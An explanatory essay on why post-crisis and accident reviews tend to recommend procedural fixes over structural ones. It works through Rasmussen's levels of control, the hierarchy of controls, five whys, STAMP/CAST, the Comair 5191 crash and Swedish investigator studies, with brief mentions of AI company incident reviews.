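# Why post-crisis reviews favour operational fixes over structural causes, and what AI companies' incident reviews can learn

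## What post-crisis reviews are, and how operational and structural causes differ

A post-crisis review is a formal examination of a crisis or accident to establish what happened and what should change. Governments hold such reviews after pandemics, companies and regulators hold them after explosions and laboratory leaks, and AI companies have begun to publish them after unwanted behaviour by their systems. Critics complain that these reviews tend to lead to new procedures, more training and extra checks, while leaving unchanged the budgets, the incentives and the decision to run the dangerous activity at all. Judging that complaint requires distinguishing between the different kinds of exercise called "reviews", and between causes that led directly to an accident and those further removed from it.

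### Four kinds of review

An after-action review is a structured discussion among the people who took part in a response. The US Army was probably the first to use it, in the 1970s, according to Stoto, Nelson and colleagues' *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* (2019). Disaster relief agencies and public health services adopted it later. The World Health Organization (WHO) encourages its member states to hold these reviews but does not require them to. Its *Guidance for after action review (AAR)* (2019) describes the usual process. A health ministry commissions the review, ideally within three months of the end of an outbreak. The responders review their own work, guided by a lead facilitator who had no direct part in it. They compare what they did with the plans and procedures in place beforehand, and look for the reasons for any gap. The ministry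 and its partners must then act on the results. WHO wants senior managers to agree to the scope in advance so that they feel committed to following up.

People who measure their conduct against a plan will notice where they departed from it, and perhaps where the plan was silly, but they have to look beyond the plan to ask whether the ministry should have had twice the staff. WHO leaves room for that question by suggesting a final meeting where the ministry shows its funding gaps to donors. Stoto and colleagues report that American reviews of the 2009 influenza pandemic differed widely in how far reviewers probed for root causes.

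A public inquiry is larger and more independent. The government sets it up and writes its terms of reference, which define the questions, dates and bodies it may examine. The chair usually comes from outside government, and the chair's team takes evidence and publishes its findings. The government then decides whether to act on them, and in Britain nothing compels it to. In *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes*, published in September 2024, the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee complained that ministers need not give reasons for rejecting a recommendation, and that nobody systematically checks on the ones they accept. It added that an inquiry cannot monitor its own recommendations because it ceases to exist once it reports. The committee wanted a new parliamentary committee to do this. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations*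 (2025) now partly fills the gap for one inquiry by giving the public access to a dashboard on implementation, though the government is monitoring its own progress.

An accident investigation is a technical and organisational inquiry into a single accident. Who commissions it depends on the accident. For a cut hand or a small fire, managers usually appoint investigators from their own staff and then decide what to do with the advice. After a large explosion, a regulator or a standing investigation board may investigate instead. A regulator's investigators can often order changes. A board has independent staff but can usually only recommend changes, which the company and its regulators must then carry out if they are to happen.

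The last kind, the postmortem, is the written incident review customary in software companies. Managers routinely expect one after a serious outage, and the team that ran the system usually writes it and carries out most of the repairs. Usually no outside body orders it, and the company decides whether anyone else may read it. The team can therefore fix its own code quickly, but it has no power to change the company's launch schedule. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz saw the same thing in factories, where investigators want above all to get the plant running again and, in his words, "putting the world right is not their problem".

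### Causes near the event and causes behind it

An operational cause is an act, setting, fault or missed step close in time and place to the event. A structural cause is a lasting condition that shaped many such acts, such as a budget, an incentive, a schedule, a regulation or the decision to run the activity at all. The psychologist James Reason made nearly the same distinction between "active failures" and "latent conditions", and Behm and Powell (2014), in *SH&E Problem Solving*, use his definitions to sort workplace accident reports. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system. Latent conditions come from the decisions of designers, builders, procedure writers and top managers, and can lie dormant for years before a local slip turns them into an accident. Reason added that these decisions are not necessarily mistaken.

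*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) set out the framework that most later writers use to place operational and structural causes. It arranges everyone who helps control a hazard into levels. Slightly simplified, there are five, from bottom to top: equipment and the staff who work with it, local management, the company, the regulator, and the government. Governments pass laws, regulators turn the laws into rules, companies turn the rules into policy, managers turn the policy into plans, and staff act on the plans. Information should travel back up through logs, incident reports and safety reviews. Causes at the bottom level are operational, and they become more structural at each higher level.

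One of Rasmussen's cases is a lorry accident that let oil into a supply of drinking water. The lowest level of his chart shows the immediate events: the lorry was going too fast on a narrow road in the snow, and its tank ruptured when it went into the ditch. The higher levels show the haulage company's schedules and the competition it faced, the road maintenance budget, the regulations on tank design, and national transport policy. The people at those levels were doing their normal jobs and trying to do them cheaply, and the side effects of their decisions combined to cause the spill.

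Rasmussen concluded from cases like this that once the ordinary work of many people has created the conditions for an accident, some normal variation in someone's behaviour will sooner or later trigger it. If a safety measure blocks one trigger, another will eventually cause the accident. This is the best theoretical reason to distrust purely operational fixes, but it rests on a particular sample. Rasmussen cites the court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, all disasters in complicated organisations under pressure to save money. Many accidents are simpler, and sometimes no other trigger is likely to replace the one that was blocked.

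### A spill, level by level

To illustrate the levels, suppose a technician in a company's research laboratory is carrying a glass bottle of toxic solvent up from the basement. The bottle slips and breaks on the stairs, and two people who breathe the vapour go to hospital. The laboratory's written rules require a padded carrier for such trips, but the technician isn't using one.

An investigator could stop there with a true finding. But as Rasmussen and Svedung (2000) explain in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, hardly anyone follows the rules to the letter in real work, which is why civil servants can go on strike simply by obeying theirs. After almost any accident, then, an investigator can find that somebody broke a rule, usually by doing what everyone does. Asking why the technician carried the bottle by hand leads to causes higher up.

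| Level | What lay behind the spill | Remedy that this level suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and staff | The technician carried a breakable bottle without a carrier | Retrain staff to use the carrier; buy the solvent in shatterproof bottles |
| Local management | One technician had the work of two that week, and was hurrying | Bring in a second technician on heavy days |
| Company | Head office had moved the solvent store to the basement to free up space | Put a small store beside the laboratory, or change to a less toxic solvent |
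| Regulator | Inspectors check how laboratories store solvents, never how they move them | Add the movement of solvents to inspections |
| Government | The law permits this solvent even where a safer one would do | Restrict it to uses that have no safer alternative |

Operational and structural causes differ by degree, so no line in the table divides them. Moving the store was a single decision that somebody made one afternoon, but it has been a standing condition of the job for every technician since.

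How much a cause mattered depends on what would have happened without it, not on its level. Nobody would have gone to hospital if the bottle had been shatterproof, whatever the law permitted. If this company habitually ignores its inspectors, the gap in the inspections made no difference to this spill. Structural causes do usually affect more situations than operational ones. The basement store affects every trip with a bottle, and the law affects every laboratory in the country.

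### How strong a remedy is

Remedies can also be ranked by action strength, which measures how little a remedy depends on people remembering to do the right thing. The idea comes from the hierarchy of controls, which Behm and Powell trace to industrial hygiene in 1929. The current version, *Hierarchy of Controls* from the American workplace safety institute NIOSH, has five levels. The best is elimination, which removes the hazard altogether. Then come substitution of something safer, engineering controls that keep the hazard away from people, administrative controls such as training and work schedules, and finally protective equipment such as gloves and respirators. The first three work without much human effort, whereas the last two need constant effort from workers and supervisors. NIOSH says the lower levels can still work and are useful while something better is on the way. Elimination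 and substitution are the hardest to fit into a process that is already running, but may be the cheapest if designers think of them at the start.

In 2001 the US Department of Veterans Affairs adapted this hierarchy for hospitals. The National Patient Safety Foundation reprinted the result in *RCA2* (2015), its guide to root cause analysis, a family of methods for tracing an event back to causes whose removal should prevent a repeat. The hospital scale has three bands. Tubing that fits only the correct socket is a stronger action. Checklists, software alerts and extra staff are intermediate actions. Training, warnings and new policies are weaker actions, which the foundation considers often necessary but unlikely to be enough alone.

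On these scales, the less toxic solvent ranks highest because it is a substitution. The shatterproof bottles and the store beside the laboratory come next, as physical changes that don't rely on anyone's memory. Adding a second technician is an intermediate action, and retraining is a weak one. The remedies for the regulator and the government have no fixed rank, because their effect depends on what they make the company do. A legal restriction that laboratories obey amounts to substitution, but an inspector's request for a written procedure on carrying bottles leads only to a weak action, even though it comes from the regulator.

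So the level of a cause and the strength of a remedy are separate, though easily confused. The strong, cheap fix in the example is at the bottom of the stack. A procedural fix, meaning one that changes rules, training, checklists or reminders but not design, resources or authority, can be aimed at any level.

In practice the two do tend to go together. Behm and Powell examined 249 investigation reports from seven organisations and found that investigators who had identified a latent failure were more likely to recommend an engineering control and less likely to recommend an administrative one. But 87.55% of all the investigations recommended an administrative control. The sample is limited because the organisations were not randomly selected and the most common events were falls, cuts and strains, which are much less serious than crises. Behm and Powell also cite an earlier analysis of 63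 investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board, an independent body that looks into serious chemical accidents. In that analysis, 42% of the recommended measures were procedural and 36% made the process inherently safer, for example by using less of a dangerous substance. The 87.55% and 42% figures are not directly comparable, since the first counts investigations and the second counts measures, but they give some reason to think that the preference for procedural fixes varies with the investigator and the accident.

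### Three ways for a structural cause to drop out

If the company's review of the spill leads only to refresher training, the basement store was left out at some stage. Hollnagel and Speziali (2008), in *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, treat an investigation as a long process that runs from planning through analysis and recommendations to carrying out the recommendations and checking their effects. A cause can be left out at several of these stages.

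The investigators may never have looked for it. Perhaps their accident model, meaning their assumptions about how accidents happen, did not include office moves, or the missing carrier met their stop rule, the criterion for when to stop looking for further causes. Official advice is against stopping so early. *Human factors in accident investigations* (2024), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, tells investigators to consider why human failures occurred, and the National Patient Safety Foundation does not accept "human error" as a root cause. Yet the reports that Behm and Powell read listed an average of 1.05 failures each. In an earlier study by Behm and a colleague, thorough research identified 6.6 causes and factors per incident, compared with the 1.2 the organisation had found.

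The investigators may instead have found the cause and recommended nothing against it, so that the basement store appears in their account of the day but not in their list of actions. They may have judged, perhaps soundly, that a new store was too expensive for the risk it removed. They may also have lacked the mandate or the nerve to question head office. The National Patient Safety Foundation tries to keep these motives apart by dividing the work. The review team should propose the most effective actions it can think of without censoring itself, top management should decide whether they are worth the cost, and anyone who rejects an action should write down why. Without such a record, outsiders often can't tell why an action is missing. If the published report doesn't mention the store, for example, a reader can't tell whether the investigators missed it or found it and left it out.

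The remaining possibility is that the investigators recommended a new store and the company agreed, but two years later the solvent is still in the basement. This is the failure that the House of Lords committee had in mind, and some evidence suggests that it affects stronger remedies more. *Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2*, a study of what health care organisations did after adverse events, rated 84 of 148 corrective actions as weak, 36 as intermediate and 15 as strong. The organisations had completed 97.6% of the weak actions, 80.6% of the intermediate ones and 73.3% of the strong ones. Only four strong actions were unfinished, however, and strong actions probably take longer anyway. The larger shortfall was in how few strong actions were planned in the first place. Even if the organisations had completed all of them, weak actions would still have outnumbered them by more than five to one.

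## The view that investigation methods decide what is found

Investigators may plan so few strong actions because their methods lead them to weak ones. Dien, Dechy and Guillaume (2012) noticed that in many industrial companies the number of incidents had stopped falling, and that similar ones seemed to recur even though the companies analysed them. They assumed that the main weakness was the method of analysis. If they are right, the problem is fairly easy to fix, because with a better method investigators would begin to report structural causes without anyone having to become braver or more independent.

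### What the manuals tell investigators to look for

The best-known evidence for this view is Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel's *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), which compared eight accident investigation manuals. The paper examined the accident model behind each manual, the range of factors the manual covered, and the activities that made up an investigation.

All the manuals used what the researchers call complex linear models. In a simple linear model, one event causes the next. In a complex one, several chains of events can run side by side, and an old weakness can combine with a new mistake. In both, an accident happens because something failed, and an investigator can find the failure by working backwards. That assumption fits badly with accidents like Rasmussen's oil spill, in which most of the people involved were doing their normal jobs.

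Lundberg and colleagues concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the model they start with, a principle they call "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". Each cause then typically becomes a specific problem to fix, which they call "What-You-Find-Is-What-You-Fix". On this account, an investigator who looks for failures will list failures, and managers will repair them one at a time.

The study covers manuals, though, and investigators don't always follow them. The manuals also generally included organisational factors alongside human and technical ones, so if an investigator using one of them left out the budget, it probably wasn't because the manual had no place for it.

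### Where each method tends to stop

The causes of any event go back indefinitely, so investigators have to stop somewhere. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, Rasmussen argued that what they name as the cause depends on a pragmatic stop rule, and that the search tends to end at something familiar that departs from normal practice and that they know how to cure. A train driver missing a signal fits this description, and the known cure is training. Rasmussen observed elsewhere that investigators typically name an error by a pilot, process operator or train driver as the root cause, and that great effort then goes into training schemes and safety campaigns. A staffing budget fits the rule badly because it is the same every week, so it doesn't look abnormal, and the investigator may not know how to get it raised.

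The simplest method is to start from the damage and work back along one chain of events. After the solvent spill, an investigator using this method would reach the missing carrier first and probably stop there, because nothing went wrong with the basement store that day.

The "five whys" technique is meant to push investigators further. It comes from Toyota, where the engineer Taiichi Ohno wanted staff to ask "why" five times about every problem, and it later spread to hospitals. *The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) applies it to a case in which a patient received another patient's medicine. One team might reason that nobody checked the patient's wristband because it was missing, because the ward's printer was broken, because a label had jammed, because the printer was poorly designed. That team would buy a better printer. Another team might start with two patients with similar names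 in the same room and work back to a shortage of nurses, an outbreak of norovirus and a culture of "just get the job done". Both chains are reasonable. Card's full diagram of the event contains 30 such paths and more than 75 causes and contributing factors, of which a team using five whys would act on one or perhaps two.

The problem with five whys is therefore more that it is narrow than that it is shallow. Card complains that its users always aim at the most distant cause, when the best remedy may be close to the event. For example, a barcode system that stops nurses from giving medicine until they scan the wristband would probably do more to prevent this error than a better printer. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) calls the method very superficial and unsuitable as a key technique for investigating incidents in complex systems. Yet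 health staff in Australia and elsewhere who took part in *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* (2025) still listed it among their methods.

James Reason's Swiss cheese model allows for more than one causal path. Each slice is a layer of defence, such as a safety valve, a supervisor's check or a rule, and each hole is a weakness in that layer. Active failures open holes briefly, while latent conditions can leave them open for years. An accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. The investigator looks for the hole in each slice, and the natural remedy is to patch a hole or add a slice. The cheapest slice to add is usually another check or rule. Investigators can also easily treat the holes separately and miss, for example, that one budget cut weakened maintenance, supervision and training together. But the model allows them to go further, since latent conditions include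 the decisions of top managers. Reason later worried that investigators were looking too far back for remote causes.

### Hindsight and two views of human error

Investigators already know there was a crash, so a warning sign that everyone overlooked seems obvious to them, and they are tempted to write that the crew "should have" seen it. In *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, the engineer Nancy Leveson objects that saying what people should have done does not explain why they did something else. She tells investigators to assume that nobody comes to work to do a bad job, and to find out why each action made sense at the time.

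The safety researcher Sidney Dekker draws a similar contrast between two views of human error. In the old view, error causes accidents, so an investigator can stop after finding an error. The company can then retrain, suspend or reprimand the person responsible, or restrict everyone with more rules and automation. In the new view, error is a symptom of deeper trouble, so the investigator goes on to examine the design of the equipment, the usefulness of the procedures and the pressure to produce.

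Dekker's contrast explains fairly well why reviews favour procedural fixes, since anyone who thinks that people cause accidents will try to change people, whichever diagram they draw. However, an investigator who takes the new view and is determined to find every action sensible may excuse real carelessness.

### Leveson's alternative: STAMP and CAST

Leveson's System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) also covers accidents in which nothing breaks. It treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a piece of software or an organisation, issues commands and receives feedback. It chooses its commands using a "process model", a representation of the state of whatever it controls. If the feedback is missing or misleading, the process model becomes inaccurate and the controller issues the wrong commands. For example, a thermostat whose sensor hangs in a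 cold corridor will keep heating a living room that is already too hot, even though every part works.

Controllers form levels much like Rasmussen's, and these levels together make up the control structure. In aviation, pilots control an aircraft, an airline controls its pilots, and a regulator controls the airline. Each level must enforce safety constraints, such as keeping aircraft off the wrong runway. An accident shows that the structure as a whole failed to enforce one of these constraints.

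The method for investigating accidents with this model is CAST, or Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory. Leveson's slides set out roughly these steps:

1. Name the hazard, and the safety constraint that somebody should have enforced.
2. Start with the physical events and identify the controls on them that were inadequate.
3. Add the people or organisations responsible for those controls, then those who controlled them in turn, going as far up as it takes to explain each inadequate control.
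4. For each controller, record its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, its mistaken beliefs, and the circumstances that made those actions seem sensible.
5. Look for poor communication between controllers, and for changes over time that raised the risk.
6. Recommend changes to the control structure, put somebody in charge of each, and check later whether they worked.

The third step changes the stop rule, because an investigator who finds a familiar error with a known cure must still explain why the level above allowed it. The fourth step guards against hindsight. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that analysts have used CAST on the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis, and suggests using it for serious AI incidents too.

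### One air crash, two methods

Before dawn on 27 August 2006, the tower at Lexington, Kentucky, cleared Comair flight 5191 to take off from runway 22, which was about 7,000 feet long. The pilots instead tried to take off from runway 26, which was unlit and 3,501 feet long, 243 feet less than their aircraft needed. The jet ran off the end and hit trees, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. Investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft.

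A five-whys chain for this crash could run as follows:

1. Why did the aircraft crash? The runway was too short for it.
2. Why was it on that runway? The pilots believed they were on runway 22.
3. Why didn't they notice the mistake? They did not compare their compass heading with the runway number.
4. Why not? Comair had no procedure telling them to.
5. Why not? Comair thought a formal procedure was unnecessary.

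The remedy is a new procedure and training in it. But the chain could equally have started with the controller, who did not notice where the aircraft was. He was working alone because the tower was short of staff, and it was short of staff because its overtime budget was too small. Five whys can therefore lead to a structural cause. Investigators choose which chain to follow, and Rasmussen's stop rule suggests they will usually choose the one about the pilots.

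Nelson (2008), in *A STAMP Analysis of the LEX Comair 5191 Accident*, worked through the crash level by level, and Leveson uses his analysis in her slides. Building work had changed the taxi route a week before the crash. The table summarises Nelson's findings, with the remedy each one suggests.

| Who | Unsafe action | Why it seemed sensible | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | Took off from runway 26 | Their chart showed the old route, the view matched what they expected of runway 22, and they knew that many airport lights were out | Accurate charts; a compass check before take-off |
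| Tower controller | Cleared the take-off without confirming the aircraft's position | He was tired and doing two jobs, and from the tower the ends of the two runways seem to overlap | A second controller |
| Tower management | Put one controller on the shift | They had heard the two-controller rule only by word of mouth and took it for a preference | A written rule, and the money to follow it |
| Comair | Left the taxiway closure out of the flight papers | It expected the airport's recorded broadcast to mention the closure | All local notices in the flight papers |
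| Airport authority | Gave the new taxi route the old route's name | Pilots knew the name, and no pilot was at the planning meeting to object | Pilots at planning meetings |
| Jeppesen, the chart publisher | Issued an outdated chart | It didn't know that its software flagged only data received in weekday business hours | Corrected software; a way for pilots to report chart errors |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Required clearer taxiway markings at only 73 of 499 airline airports | It thought only the busiest airports needed them | The same markings at every airline airport |

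The CAST analysis produces more remedies, and several of them concern staffing, money and regulation. Some of the difference comes from effort, since Nelson wrote a thesis and a five-whys chain takes minutes. Nelson was also a Comair pilot who did safety work for the pilots' union, and he relied heavily on the union's submission to the official investigation. He criticises the pilots' mistake much less harshly than the company's campaign to cut their pay, which he thinks distracted them. Another analyst using CAST might have weighed the mistake and the campaign differently.

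A fairer comparison is with the official investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). According to the NTSB's *Attempted Takeoff From Wrong Runway Comair Flight 5191*, the probable cause was the crew's failure to use the available cues and to check that they were on the right runway. The contributing factors were the pilots' irrelevant conversation while taxiing and the FAA's failure to require a specific clearance for every runway crossing. In a press release (2007), the NTSB's chairman put the accident down to "poor human performance", which looks like the old view of human error.

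The NTSB's recommendations went beyond the cause it had named. Insurance Journal (2007) reported that only one of the five new recommendations dealt with steps for pilots, while two were aimed at air traffic controllers. The safety issues in the NTSB's summary include better airport markings and cockpit displays or alerts that would show pilots which runway they were on. The list leaves out Jeppesen's software and the tower's overtime budget. But Nelson took much of his evidence, including Comair's reliance on the airport broadcast, from interviews by the board's investigators. The board therefore had at least some of the evidence he used, and its list is narrower partly because of what it did with that evidence.

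Some structural changes followed even without a CAST investigation. The FAA gave the Lexington tower more controllers and overtime money, and extended the clearer markings to all airline airports. Jeppesen corrected its software. Nelson considers these changes too narrow, because they dealt only with the situations this accident had exposed.

### Do different methods lead to different recommendations?

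Direct comparisons give the view some support. Canham, Jun and Waterson (2018), in *Integrating systemic accident analysis into patient safety incident investigation practices*, analysed the same health care incident with both root cause analysis and STAMP. The root cause analysis led mainly to remedies aimed at individuals, while the STAMP analysis produced more remedies aimed at the system. Wong (2004), in *A STAMP model of the Überlingen aircraft collision accident*, studied the 2002 mid-air collision over southern Germany. His recommendations agreed with those of the official report and added several new ones, which suggests that STAMP extended the conventional investigation more than it contradicted it.

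Each of these studies covers a single event, so the effect of the method is hard to separate from that of the analyst. People who choose STAMP are probably already interested in organisations. A better test would give many investigators the same evidence and assign their methods at random. It would also check whether people using the same method agree with one another, a question examined in *Comparing the identification of recommendations by different accident investigators* (Johnson, Oltedal and Holloway, 2012). In 2023, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* noted that little was still known about the reliability of systemic methods, including CAST. Benner (2003) complained that researchers judged methods by inconsistent criteria, so nobody could say which was better. A longer list of systemic recommendations also does not by itself show that fewer accidents will follow.

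More recent reviews are cautious. Wong and Pawlicki, in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025), accept that methods based on chains of events can be effective. They recommend examining managers, suppliers and regulators systematically where resources allow, but warn that the systemic approach takes effort to learn. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that any analysis is valid only within the frame the analyst chooses, and that a very detailed STAMP analysis may give false confidence that a system is safe. Nelson's control structure, for example, ends at the FAA, and the FAA's budget battles with Congress appear only as background. A CAST analysis stops at a higher level, but the analyst still has to choose where.

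A good method also does little for investigators who don't follow it. Root cause analysis should take a team past the first error it finds, but *It's time to step it up* (2020), an article on health care investigations, reports that teams often concentrate on the first causal factor they identify, such as an unfollowed procedure. It also cites a review of 302 root cause analyses in which most solutions were training, process changes and reinforcement of existing policy. Workload may be part of the explanation, and a new manual would help only with gaps in the method. *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)* (Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson, 2022) found that investigators systematically overlook some issues because of gaps in their methods, and others because of the pressure they work under.

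The problem has persisted even though better tools are available. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) reports that regulators in several countries still want more rigorous analyses that uncover underlying causes. Companies may have been slow to adopt systemic methods, but some structural causes persist even after investigators have found them. Both the pilots and the controller at Lexington were short of sleep, and the FAA's rules on duty and rest dated from the 1930s. Using conventional methods, the NTSB had already found that fatigue contributed to several earlier accidents. It had kept fatigue on its list of most wanted safety improvements for the 16 years since 1990, but it had no power to change the rules. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel themselves published a second study in 2010 on how considerations other than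 causes shape what investigators recommend.

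## The view that mandates, blame and power decide what is recommended

That second study supports a rival view, that better methods would change little because organisations limit what their reviewers can examine and say. *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010) draws on interviews with 22 Swedish accident investigators. *Olycksutredning och sedan?* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues, 2012), a later report on the same interviews, lists six from health care, four from road safety, and three each from rail, shipping, nuclear power and the national workplace safety authority. The investigators believed they followed the ideal of finding the causes of an accident and then fixing them, but their own descriptions of the work suggested otherwise.

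Ben Hutchinson, a safety specialist who summarised the study under the same title, lists the constraints on investigators. Some lacked time, money or knowledge of the job, and some had trouble interviewing people outside their own company. Managers did not always welcome criticism, which made it harder to examine management's part in the accident. Investigators also picked remedies because they were cheap or had been planned before the accident. Nobody complained about poor methods, and the researchers thought that more thorough methods were generally good but would not remove most of these constraints.

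Most of the constraints on investigators resembled the conditions that lead to accidents, such as a lack of time or money, more than errors of reasoning. An investigator may have no time to interview head office, just as the technician carrying the bottle upstairs was in a hurry. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", the researchers' term for causes that already had a practical remedy. The Human Diver's *Stop Rules* (2026), an essay on diving accidents that draws on the study, reports that this was the investigators' most common rule for deciding when to stop.

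The interviews show that the constraints exist, but not how often they change a recommendation. The interviewees' silence about methods is also weak evidence that the methods were good, since people trained in one method may not notice what it leaves out. A method can also take some account of constraints. Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson, for example, designed their search for blind spots so that investigators in Swedish air traffic control would discuss what hampered their own investigations. But identifying a constraint, such as a manager's dislike of criticism, doesn't remove it.

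### What the mandate allows

In October 2010 a patient was recovering from heart surgery in an intensive care unit at a Swedish university hospital. The unit was running short of beds, so doctors moved the patient to another intensive care unit, run by the cardiology department. A nurse found the patient lifeless there during the night. *One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) compares the reports of the three bodies that investigated: the hospital, the national health regulator, and the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority, an independent board that examines serious accidents of all kinds.

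The reviews had different mandates. The hospital asked its team to identify the causes and find a routine that would prevent a repeat, so it had chosen a procedural type of remedy before the team began work. The regulator had to decide whether the hospital had met its legal duties, which it could do without asking why there were too few beds. The board could investigate more freely, but by law it can address recommendations only to regulators, so it could not have told the hospital to open more beds.

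Terms of reference can also exclude a cause by date or organisation. If head office orders a review of "events in the laboratory on the day of the spill", the investigators have no mandate to examine head office's decision to move the solvent store the year before. Head office may not have intended this. Narrow terms keep a review affordable, and a review with no limits might never finish.

Political leaders sometimes narrow a review deliberately. *Governing after crisis* (Boin, McConnell and 't Hart, 2008) includes restricting the terms of reference among the tools leaders use to shape the debate after a crisis. Leaders can also choose a sympathetic chair, withhold information or avoid a public inquiry. The book's closing chapter, *Conclusions* (2008), gives an example from Belgium, where opposition parties demanded a wide parliamentary inquiry after dioxin contaminated food. Several weeks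 later, some of those parties entered government and then tried to narrow the inquiry.

### Who receives the report, and who might sue

At the Swedish hospital, the head of the department where the patient died commissioned the internal investigation, and four of the team's five members worked in that department. Such people know the work well, but they would be criticising their own manager and colleagues if they looked for causes higher in the organisation.

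Trevor Kletz thought this was a common problem. In a passage that Behm and Powell quote, he wrote that investigators "may be in a difficult position" when they feel that company policy or culture is an underlying cause. The investigator's superiors probably wrote the policy and may decide on the investigator's next promotion, whereas recommending new training offends none of them. Behm and Powell suggest that this may help explain why investigators still recommend so many weak remedies, but they read only the finished reports, so their data can't test it.

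Legal liability gives companies another reason for caution. Behm and Powell describe an incident investigation as "discoverable", meaning the other side in a lawsuit can demand to see it. If an investigator writes that head office knew the basement store was dangerous, the injured workers' lawyer can use that against the company. The company's own lawyers may prefer a short report that lists new precautions and doesn't explain why the old ones were missing. When Behm and Powell asked companies for reports, most that refused said a manager or the legal department did not want to share them.

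That is evidence that companies guard their reports, but not that lawyers rewrite them. Liability also doesn't always give a company a reason to blame the worker, since in many countries an employer has to pay for its employees' negligence. Fear of lawsuits should therefore make reports vague about everyone's mistakes, including the technician's.

### Deadlines and remedies that somebody can carry out

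Structural causes usually take longer to establish, because the investigator has to interview more people and read older documents. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a 2010 survey of 108 Swedish investigators, found that time was a major constraint and that staff were short too. But extra time does not guarantee that a review will identify structural causes. The hospital took four months to produce its 14-page report on the heart patient, while the accident board took 33 months and wrote 81 pages. Wrigstad and colleagues found that both reports placed the causes close to the death in time and place.

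A recommendation also needs somebody to carry it out. *Recommendations*, a chapter in a handbook on incident reporting, advises investigators to address each one to a person or body able to act on it, because organisations may otherwise pass it back and forth. This is sensible, but it favours causes that a particular person or body can fix. An investigator can write to the head of the laboratory about bottle carriers, but would find it much harder to identify who should act on competition among haulage companies, one of the causes of the oil spill Rasmussen describes.

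Powerful outsiders can escape scrutiny in the same way. The founder of The Human Diver recently trained staff at a construction company whose client often pressed them to deliver, which led to mistakes and accidents. He asked whether the incident reports ever mentioned the client, and they did not.

Organisations disagree about how far investigators should let practical limits shape their recommendations. *Recommendations* contrasts the US Army, which tells its boards not to let existing budgets or staffing influence them too much, with small hospital reporting schemes that "target the doable". The hospital schemes relied on volunteers and kept producing safety improvements for more than a decade, so a modest scope can work well. But modest changes did not prevent a friendly-fire accident at a military range in Kuwait. After four earlier incidents in eight months, those responsible had made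 local changes, such as altering the target and building a tower with a red cross on its white roof. Investigators of the accident concluded that pilots still found it hard to see observation posts and targets.

Managers can reject whatever investigators propose, and investigators learn to expect it. Lundberg and colleagues describe four kinds of resistance to a recommendation: the remedy costs too much, or its recipient doesn't want to follow the rules, demands a stronger justification, or doesn't consider safety very important. They warn that even a balanced investigation can produce lopsided results if some types of remedy are never accepted. The National Patient Safety Foundation tells review teams not to censor themselves, but that is difficult for investigators whose expensive proposals have repeatedly been rejected.

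### Closure

Boin and colleagues argue that after a crisis, leaders have to show that they are changing something while reassuring people that the system they run is basically sound. Small changes to procedures do both. A minister can close the matter by announcing that all staff have completed the new training, but if the review finds that the ministry has half the staff it needs, the matter stays open until somebody provides the money to hire more.

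Closure benefits staff and the public as well as leaders. Staff want to get back to their work, and an authoritative account can help a shaken public recover. But people may come to judge a review by whether it ended the argument, which it can do without having found the right causes.

### Four theories of what reviews are for

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow explained the preference for operational causes by comparing the consequences of each possible finding. He argued that blaming a plant's design could mean enormous costs for shutdowns and rebuilding, and that blaming management would threaten the people in charge. Blaming the operators leaves the system as it was, apart from some advice about better training. Perrow also believed that complex systems in which one failure quickly sets off another will always be capable of catastrophe. Blaming the operators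 therefore also lets the owners avoid the even more awkward question of whether they should run the system at all.

Boin and colleagues see the aftermath of a crisis as more of a contest, in which rival groups argue over whether it was an isolated event or a symptom of deeper failure, and whether a few people or many were responsible. Leaders mostly defend existing institutions, but they can lose. The result may be "fine tuning" of procedures, reform of an important policy, or, rarely, a "paradigm shift" in which a government abandons its whole approach. Their table of 14 crises records at least some fine tuning in most cases and policy reform in seven. They suspect that reform comes when fine tuning alone is no longer politically sustainable. They did not choose the crises as a representative sample, so the proportions mean little, but the cases show that reform was possible.

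The political scientist Thomas Birkland doubts that many reports contain real lessons. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argued that officials often produce them to prove that somebody in authority has "done something". He adapted the term "fantasy documents" from the sociologist Lee Clarke, who had applied it to plans written before disasters. In a later summary, *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013), Birkland describes five common outcomes:

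- The government changes policy without trying to learn from the event.
- Investigators produce an incomplete report that states the obvious or protects officials.
- Policy changes, but in ways that have little to do with the investigators' recommendations.
- Investigators do careful work and nothing changes.
- Investigators do careful work and sensible changes follow from it.

Birkland's examples suggest that structural change is not always a sign of learning. The US government launched the Department of Homeland Security, a huge reorganisation, two days before it established the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001. He also notes that investigators tend to favour solutions that serve their own interests, as when engineers call for more spending on infrastructure, so a demand for a bigger budget can reflect as little learning as a new checklist.

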